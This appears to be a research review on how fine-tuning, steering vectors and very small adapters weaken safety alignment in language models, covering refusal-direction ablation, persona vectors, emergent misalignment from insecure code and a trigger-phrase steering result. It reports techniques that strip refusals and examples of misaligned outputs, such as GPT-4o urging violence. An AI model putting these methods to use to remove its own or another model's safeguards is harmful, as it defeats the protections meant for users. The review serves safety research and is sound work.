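The first theorem gives the cost of entering the sensitive directions:

alignment loss ≥ ½‖F^½P(w − w₀)‖² − O(‖w − w₀‖³)

The O term is a remainder no larger than some constant times the expression in brackets. Moving twice as far into the sensitive directions therefore does about four times as much damage.

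The second theorem gives the speed of the drift. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about −tg + ½t²Gg. By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, which leaves the second:

‖F^½P(w(t) − w₀)‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λ₁εt − O(t³)

Here λ₁ is the largest sensitivity in F. The distance grows as t² and the alignment loss grows as the square of the distance, so the loss grows as t⁴. The leading term of this fourth-power law is γ²t⁴/8.

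The proof has a gap here. The first theorem leaves a remainder of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. If the main term were 0.125t⁴ and the remainder 0.1t³, the lower bound would be negative, and so guarantee nothing, until t reached 0.8. The law needs a further assumption that the remainder is small.

The theory also assumes that the released model already gives the ideal responses, although an appendix relaxes this. It covers only the early part of training, and it treats training as a smooth flow along the gradient, whereas real training proceeds in separate steps on random batches, often with momentum. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but this is true only if all three conditions hold. They did not measure the coupling γ, which would take too much computation for real models.

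### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Refusals depend on b, with a sensitivity of 100, and the new task has the loss

L = −a − 0.1ab

Under gradient flow, each weight moves at a rate equal to minus its gradient:

da/dt = 1 + 0.1b

db/dt = 0.1a

At the start a is 0, so training does not push b at all, and a check of the first gradient would find no threat to refusals. But a soon grows to about t, which pushes b at a rate of 0.1t, so b grows as 0.05t². The alignment loss is then

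½ × 100 × b² ≈ 0.125t⁴

That is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. In the theory, this corresponds to γ = 1.

If b is frozen at 0, a still grows and the model learns the new task with no alignment loss. Freezing b therefore blocks this route, as confinement is meant to do.

But suppose a belongs to a module with another weight, c, which feeds into the same later computation as b. Refusals now depend on b + c, and the new task's loss is −a − 0.1ac. The core weight b stays fixed, but c grows as 0.05t², so the alignment loss is again 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2.

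More generally, freezing the core sets its part of the update to zero and leaves only the module's part, dₘ:

alignment loss ≈ ½dₘᵀFₘₘdₘ

Fₘₘ is the part of F for the module's own weights. Freezing the core weights protects alignment to the extent that Fₘₘ is small along the directions in which training moves the module's weights. Null-space methods, which remove the sensitive part of each update, must meet the same condition when used within a module.

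### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues tested their ideas on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They first estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated it, as the first condition requires. Part of this pattern comes from the small sample, because a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 directions with nonzero sensitivity.

They then trained both models on seven datasets, with rank-64 adapters and with full fine-tuning. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The "selected instructions" in the table are Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out because they damage safety:

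| Training data | Qwen, adapter | Qwen, full | LLaMA, adapter | LLaMA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School maths | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Selected instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
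| Harmful requests and answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Freezing the core weights did not consistently prevent harmful behaviour. When LLaMA was trained with an adapter on summaries or maths, it stayed as safe as it was at release. When it was trained on risky financial advice, it became more harmful with an adapter than with full fine-tuning. Qwen became much more harmful after maths training with either method. Two of LLaMA's harmfulness scores with an adapter were 1.10, slightly below its original 1.11, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

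To predict the damage, they calculated an overlap score from the change in each weight matrix, ΔW:

overlap = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW))

Here, vec turns the matrix into one long vector, R is a random projection that shortens it to 4,096 numbers, and F is the Fisher matrix in that smaller space. Computing the score requires a trained model but no safety test. For full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm. However, it did not single out the selected instructions, which raised LLaMA's score to 3.70.

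Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap score did not track harm for adapters. They suggest that intruder dimensions, the new singular vectors that adapters introduce, make the original model's F a poor guide. They also suspect that adapters depend more on curvature coupling, which the score leaves out. Either explanation is possible, but the score failed in the case that matters most for confinement, where the core weights are frozen and only a module learns.

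The measurements by Guo and colleagues only partly support the theory. In Llama, the most sensitive direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. But safety training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, whereas Springer and colleagues describe alignment as sitting in sharply curved directions. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the sensitivity of refusals again in the last layers, by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix. Part of the earlier drop may be an effect of the measure, since the gradients on a refusal are small when the model is already nearly certain to give it.

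### What this leaves open for memory slots

Springer and colleagues did not test memory layers, but their formula can be applied to them. If the model never reads a particular slot when processing harmful requests or refusals, that slot's value cannot affect those answers, and its rows and columns in Fₘₘ are exactly zero. If the model does read the slot at some token, the gradient on the slot's value is proportional to the slot's softmax weight s, so its sensitivity is proportional to s². A slot with a weight of 0.67 is about 55 times as sensitive as one with a weight of 0.09 on the same token.

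Coupling can change a slot only if that slot is in the set chosen for training, however strongly the curvature links it to other slots. But this set differs from batch to batch, so a slot that is fixed for one batch may be trainable for the next.

The theory's assumption of smoothness holds more easily in a model with one memory layer than with several. With one layer, if training changes only values, the model always reads the same slots with the same weights for a given text. With several, a new value in a lower layer changes the queries in a higher one, and a slot can suddenly enter or leave the top k, which an approximation based on small, smooth changes does not cover. The choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model can change suddenly in the same way.

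A developer could record which memory slots the model reads while processing a large set of harmful requests and generating its refusals, then measure how many of those slots an update would change. If the update would change none of them, the model's answers to those requests would stay the same. The model might still read a changed slot when a request is worded differently.

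## Refusal and persona as a few directions in the model's activations

The module size needed to weaken refusals depends on how the model represents refusal. For several dispositions, adding one fixed vector to the residual stream greatly changes behaviour, and storing that vector takes only a few thousand weights.

### How researchers find and test a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing a model's average activations on two sets of texts. For refusal, the sets are harmful and harmless requests. For a character trait, they are answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

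r = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

Suppose activations had only two components and averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The direction r would then be (4, 0). Averaging cancels most of what varies within each set, such as the topic of a request, and keeps what differs consistently between the sets.

A consistent difference may still have nothing to do with behaviour, so researchers run two causal tests. They add the direction to the activations, which is called steering, or remove the activations' component along it, which is called ablation:

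steering: h′ = h + αr

ablation: h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

α sets the strength, and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the example, ablation turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). If steering makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal. If ablation stops the model from refusing harmful requests, its refusals depend on the direction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and found one direction in each model that passed both. When they added this direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

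### Several directions for refusal

Later work confirmed that one direction can control refusal, but found that other directions can too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that pass both tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. The difference of means evidently captures something besides refusal, because ablating it in Gemma 2 9B lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating their trained direction lowered it only to 56.7.

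They also found whole cones of refusal directions:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other, and every direction in the cone controls refusal. Even when two directions are at right angles, ablating one can change what later layers compute, including how strongly the other appears there. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are ablated, and still found more than one.

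A model may also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 research that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. This fits the earlier result that fine-tuned models stopped refusing while a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions and to tasks a model cannot perform. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the form of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or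 asked for missing information. Ablation separated the kinds more clearly. With the safety direction ablated, models rarely refused on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably, beyond which extra directions add little. In two small models, one direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, although different extraction methods gave different vectors that worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in general, which includes refusing harmless questions when instructed to decline everything.

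Refusal of harmful requests is therefore easy to control but harder to protect than the single-direction result suggests. Even if a developer stops updates from moving activations along one known refusal direction, the updates can still move them along another.

### Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the difference of means to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in words. Another model writes pairs of instructions that encourage and discourage the trait, and the model under study answers questions under both. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. Researchers can use the vector to steer the model, or to monitor it by measuring how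 far its activations point along the vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this pipeline for 240 traits.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with instructing the model on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and instructions 87.9. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. But for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4 and instructions 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply knowledge. If so, it may be easier to change a disposition with a very small module than to store a body of facts in one. Steering also made answers much less coherent, so a high steering score does not mean the model would be usable as an assistant.

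Directions also help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful or hostile on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

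The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The proposed explanation is that the model learned many kinds of characters in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one reduces the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

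The feature could serve as an early warning, because its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

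Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted such a structure from an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to show that it exists before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the wording of the answers could not explain the difference in activations. This difference yielded a few directions, which Nadaf then removed from the residual stream throughout narrow training on bad data. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after the same training without the removal. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model's activations raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

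The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not block only the side effects. When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight gradient instead of the activations, misalignment hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal). An update restricted in this way can evidently still move the activations in the unwanted directions.

### Why a rank-1 adapter resembles a steering vector

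Suppose an adapter of rank 1 is attached to a matrix W that writes directly to the residual stream. Its output has almost the same form as steering with a vector v:

adapter: Wx + (a·x)b

steering: Wx + αv

Steering and a rank-one adapter both add a multiple of one fixed vector, v for steering and b for the adapter. With steering the multiple α is constant, while with the adapter it is a·x, so the vector a determines how strongly the adapter acts on each input x. Suppose training has made b equal to v. If a·x is 2.1 on a medical question and 1.9 on a recipe, the adapter acts like a steering vector of strength about 2 on both. If the values are 2.1 and 0.02, it has almost no effect on the recipe.

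*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-1 adapter in these terms, and *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the comparison to higher ranks. An adapter on a matrix deeper inside a layer affects the stream less directly, because there may be a non-linear step between the matrix and the stream.

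Experiments suggest that trained adapters often do what the algebra shows is possible. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option without telling it which option was risky, and afterwards it described itself as a risk-taker. Although each adapter could have used 64 directions, nearly all of its additions lay along a single line when they compared what it added to 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. Steering vectors trained on the same tasks without an adapter generally worked at least as well as the adapters.

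One fixed vector can also reproduce much of what full fine-tuning does to a model's disposition. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gives in to a cue in the prompt. The base model gave in at a rate of 0.18. Adding a single vector to its activations raised the rate to 0.87. This vector was the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on prompts without a cue. A random vector of similar length left the rate at 0.18.

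Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, did something similar with harmful behaviour. They trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and measured its average effect on the activations over 6,000 coding requests. Adding three times this average to the original model's activations made it give coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, and in several categories more often than the fine-tuned model. Because they tripled the average, the result does not show that the constant part of the adapter's effect is as harmful at its natural strength.

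The resemblance helps explain why the number of weights in a module is a poor guide to how much it can change behaviour. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters, and a memory slot that a model reads on most tokens could in principle add a similar vector. But a module has this effect only if it learns such a direction during training.

### How harmless steering weakens refusals

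A vector built for a harmless purpose can overlap with directions that refusal depends on. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered models to comply more readily with ordinary requests and found that they also complied with harmful ones more often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 86% to 30%, and Gemma-7B's fell from 90% to 68%. Vectors that made models answer in JSON, a structured data format, also lowered refusal rates, but by less.

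Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, asked whether the harmful part of such a vector can be separated from the useful part. They steered three models on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them with harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector helped only a little. They then trained a different direction, d̂, and removed that instead:

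v* = v − (d̂·v)d̂

Training chose d̂ to preserve refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits: the steering had to keep most of its intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests could not rise. The table gives average attack success rates:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
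| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases were far more severe than the average. Llama's worst attack success rate was 4.7% without steering, 51.2% with the original vector and 8.3% with the repaired one. In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the repaired vector than with no steering, so the repair did more than remove a side effect. This is possible because the training objective rewards extra refusals of harmful requests within the two limits.

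Steering doesn't always weaken refusals much. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a disagreeable persona in several ways. The attack success rate was 47.8% when a prompt described the persona, but 3.8% when a steering vector produced it.

A confined update could lower safety in the same way as a steering vector, but it might be harder to repair. Li and Kasneci removed one direction from a fixed vector, whereas a higher-rank adapter can add different vectors to different tokens.

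### Whether misaligned models share a direction or a circuit

If misalignment shifted every model's activations in the same direction, a developer could monitor that direction after every update. In an influential 2025 result, models trained on different kinds of bad advice had misalignment directions with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggested that the direction is shared.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction for misalignment depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice increased misalignment, whereas ablating that model's own direction reduced it. Even rewriting the medical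 advice as computer code, with the same content, lowered the similarity to 0.46 in a Qwen model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found different directions for different subjects and no single "evilness" vector.

Li, Dai and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. The trained model's answers tended to be more malicious when a question's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. This counts against the idea that narrow training simply switches on a complete evil persona.

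In October 2026 Haseeb and Tahir, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three adapters. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

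| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between misaligned models. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one model into another, the copied outputs restored 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers.

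This is good but narrow evidence that the three models share important components. The replacement test used only nine questions and one base model. All three datasets contain bad advice given in conversation, and Li, Dai and colleagues also found similar directions for this type of data, so insecure code would have been a harder test.

### How much a direction depends on the method

Some of the variation between directions reflects how researchers extract them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small steering strength, a vector v changes the output by about αJv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the layers above. If another vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then

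J(v + u) = Jv

so v and v + u are indistinguishable by their effects on the output. The low similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms. In keeping with this, Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a steering vector with different random seeds and got vectors that did the same job but had little similarity to each other.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 388 traits several times, using a different pair of characters each time. The median correlation was 0.595 between directions for the same trait and 0.003 between directions for different traits. A developer who monitors a persona vector is therefore measuring something real, but another reasonable choice of examples would give a somewhat different reading.

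### Values richer than refusal

Refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, which may be why one direction can control it. But a model's values also include honesty, fairness and respect for a user's choices, and these can conflict. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a separate vector for each of the basic human values in a standard psychological theory, and adds two together to steer towards a person's main values. Misalignment also takes different forms. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently, and that one behaviour can change a lot even when the overall rate is low.

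A set of values that needs many directions is not necessarily safe from a small module. If ten traits each have their own direction, an adapter needs rank 10 to adjust them independently, but a single vector can shift all ten at once:

v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₁₀v₁₀

Because the numbers c₁ to c₁₀ fix the proportions, the vector can make a model more honest in one situation and more tactful in another only if later layers respond to it differently. This sometimes happens. For example, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a constant vector that made a model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared, apparently because the frozen attention layers reacted to the phrase. A small module can thus use distinctions that the core model already encodes.

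These experiments mostly strengthen or weaken tendencies that a model acquired in pretraining or post-training. They do not show that a few directions could give it new, coherent values and sensible judgement about how to weigh them. Damaging existing values may take far less capacity, since one vector is enough to push a model towards malice in every situation. Knowing when honesty should give way to kindness may depend on much of what the core weights contain.

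## What very small adapters can change

A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million trainable numbers, far more than some changes need. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

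With 120 trained numbers, the model reached 95%, and training a single number raised its score by about four points. Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

### How 13 numbers can matter

The method, called TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix W and keeps only the r strongest parts. It then changes the matrix to

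W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

V holds the r leading input directions, U holds the matching output directions, and Σ holds their strengths. All three stay frozen. R is a small r × r matrix built from fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ:

R = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cᵤPᵤ

Training changes only the numbers c₁ to cᵤ. Many of the model's matrices can share these numbers, so the total can fall to 13 or even one. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments.

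Suppose an input has components of 3 and 1 along a matrix's two leading input directions, and the matrix's strengths in those directions are 10 and 8. The frozen matrix produces 30 along its first output direction and 8 along its second. If the only trained number is 0.1 and its random matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, −1), the update adds 3 to the first output and 4 to the second, which increases the second by half.

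An ordinary adapter can make a layer produce output in directions it barely used before. TinyLoRA can only strengthen, weaken or remix the layer's strongest existing signals. Because 26 bytes are too few to hold a method for solving word problems, that knowledge must already be in the frozen weights or in the fixed structure around them. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions, which often helps with maths, but they did not test this explanation separately.

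*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that reinforcement learning selects abilities the model already has. It reports that an adapter trained on only 100 problems matched the accuracy of models trained with full reinforcement learning. It suggests this is possible because reinforcement learning changes a model's choices at only a few points in a solution, where the original model was uncertain how to continue.

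The gap between the two kinds of training comes from what the update has to store in each. In supervised training, the loss counts every token of the worked solution, including whether the writer began with "First" or "To start", and a tiny update can use up its capacity on such details. In reinforcement learning, wording that doesn't affect the answer appears in both right and wrong attempts, so its effects tend to cancel out. Each scored attempt supplies at most one bit. Three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, therefore supply at most 90,000 bits, while the 13 numbers store 208 bits.

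Some of the 15-point gain may reflect the format of the answers. In a second experiment with a different training set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Its average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, so the tiny update also helped with harder problems. Full fine-tuning raised that average to 55.2%.

The effect also depends on the model. Llama models barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five numbers, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less to learn. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of full fine-tuning, so a module of fixed size may have more influence over a larger model.

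### From maths to conduct

Morris and colleagues tested only maths, but adapters can also hold much of what post-training teaches. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment on LLaMA-7B in which reinforcement learning from human feedback worked at least as well with an adapter as with full fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes in its review of earlier research that adapters can also remove refusal training cheaply.

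If small updates work by selecting what a model can already do, they should also be able to select the malicious characters it learned in pretraining. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature misaligned it far more than any fine-tuning did, and the highest misalignment rate from fine-tuning was 35%. Emergent misalignment shows that training can select such a character even when nobody intends it.

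### The original finding and the rank-1 cases

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The code had flaws, such as openings for database attacks, that no comment mentioned. When asked about other subjects after this training, GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

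Drake and Eberstadt give the original rates as about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect. The second control suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered, since the code was still insecure.

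Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. They also trained on openly bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of the code. In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a rank-1 version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used it to steer the original model. They also removed the direction from the rank-1 version and from two related ones. A rank-1 adapter resembles a steering vector, so it makes sense that rank 1 is enough.

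In 2026 the same group offered a reason why training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior on other subjects. They found that broad misalignment has a lower training loss and is more stable than misalignment limited to the subject of the data. A model that must learn to give bad advice only about medicine has to represent both the bad advice and the limit on where it applies, whereas a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to represent a limit.

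### Adapters and full fine-tuning on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt asked whether the size of the update affects how far misalignment spreads. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code, either with a rank-32 adapter on all its linear layers or by changing every weight. Both methods used the same examples, prompt format and number of steps. Each trained model answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code 100 times each, and they counted the answers that another model judged both coherent and misaligned.

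The rates of 3.4% and 0.3% mentioned earlier combine four training runs of the chat version. In those runs, 109 of 3,200 answers were misaligned with an adapter, and 11 of 3,200 with full fine-tuning. The base version showed the same pattern, at 1.8% with an adapter and 0.1% with full fine-tuning. When a fifth run is included, the adapter produced clear misalignment in the chat version in four of five runs. In the other run the rate was 0.1%, the same as after training on secure code.

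Full fine-tuning at a low learning rate reached about the same training loss as an adapter trained with the same software, but it produced 6 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 28 out of 800 (3.5%) for the adapter. The adapter's higher rate of misalignment therefore did not come from fitting the data more closely.

Drake and Eberstadt then varied the adapter's rank:

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers |
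|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The rank-32 figure is higher than 3.4% because it comes from a single run outside the four pooled ones. Training on code sometimes makes the models answer an ordinary question with a program. The second column of percentages corrects for this by counting only prose answers, and the rate still falls steadily.

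### Why a small update might reuse a persona

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training strengthens the model's existing malicious persona, which makes such code somewhat more likely. With a higher rank or full fine-tuning, the model can learn the narrow skill directly, without relying on the persona.

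Suppose learning the skill properly takes 20 directions and lowers the loss by 1.0, while the persona takes one direction and lowers it by 0.3. If each of the 20 directions contributes equally, a rank-1 adapter lowers the loss by 0.05 if it learns one direction of the skill and by 0.3 if it learns the persona. A rank-64 adapter can learn the whole skill, and adding the persona then lowers the loss only a little further.

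Several measurements fit this account. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the original model's activations towards the persona, its loss on insecure code fell. The same push made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. The adapter's weight changes were concentrated along the persona direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Checkpoints saved during full fine-tuning showed no early burst of misalignment that later training might have suppressed.

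The size of the weight change did not explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt penalised large changes during full fine-tuning, and misalignment stayed at about 1% or less even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code.

They also tested the account by changing the prompt. If the persona helps only because it makes insecure code more likely, a prompt that presents the code as a requested security exercise should make the persona unnecessary. When they added this prompt during training, the rate fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs. But in the run where they report it, the share of the model's programs that were insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%, so the prompt may have worked partly by reducing what the model learned.

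Other results fit less well. Pushing the model towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, about 70% as much as it did on insecure code, so most of the benefit had little to do with security flaws. Drake and Eberstadt also built a second persona vector from a description of the trait, without using a misaligned fine-tuned model. They expected the adapter's weight changes to be concentrated along this vector too, but the changes were not.

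The evidence that higher ranks learned the narrow skill better is mixed as well. The rank-64 adapter had a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapter (0.145 versus 0.198), but almost the same share of the two models' coherent code was insecure (10.2% and 10.3%).

### Where the rank result stops

The comparison of ranks used one training run at each rank, and the order changed with the learning rate:

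| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.00001 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.00003 | 3.8% | 0.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing, so there was no misalignment to spread. Before these runs, Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate. They now describe the result as a joint effect of rank and learning rate, since both affect how much an adapter learns.

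The pattern also did not appear in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B models, where misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. But a single run on the coding version of the 32B model matched the main result, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400 for the adapter and 1 out of 160 for full fine-tuning.

When the models were trained on bad medical advice, the advantage of full fine-tuning almost disappeared. The chat version of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 22.1% of the time after full fine-tuning and 25.1% with a rank-32 adapter. Training on good medical advice led to rates of 1% or less. Drake and Eberstadt also reduced the fully fine-tuned model's weight changes to their strongest directions, and misalignment returned gradually as they restored more directions. So the misalignment was spread over many directions, unlike a shortcut that uses only one.

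They propose that bad medical advice lies closer to broad misalignment in the model's representations than insecure code does, so training on it produces broad misalignment whatever the module's capacity. Their direct measurements of this distance were too weak to confirm the explanation. How openly harmful the data is doesn't explain the difference. Another model rated the extreme-sports advice as the most openly harmful of four datasets, but full fine-tuning on it gave a rate of only 6.4%, compared with 13.9% for risky financial advice.

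Full fine-tuning on insecure code can also misalign other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after full-weight training through OpenAI's service, and in two large Qwen models after training with rank-32 adapters. But training a small adapter on insecure code often has no such effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code with rank-32 adapters. The 12 models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of the module.

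### How fragile the effect is

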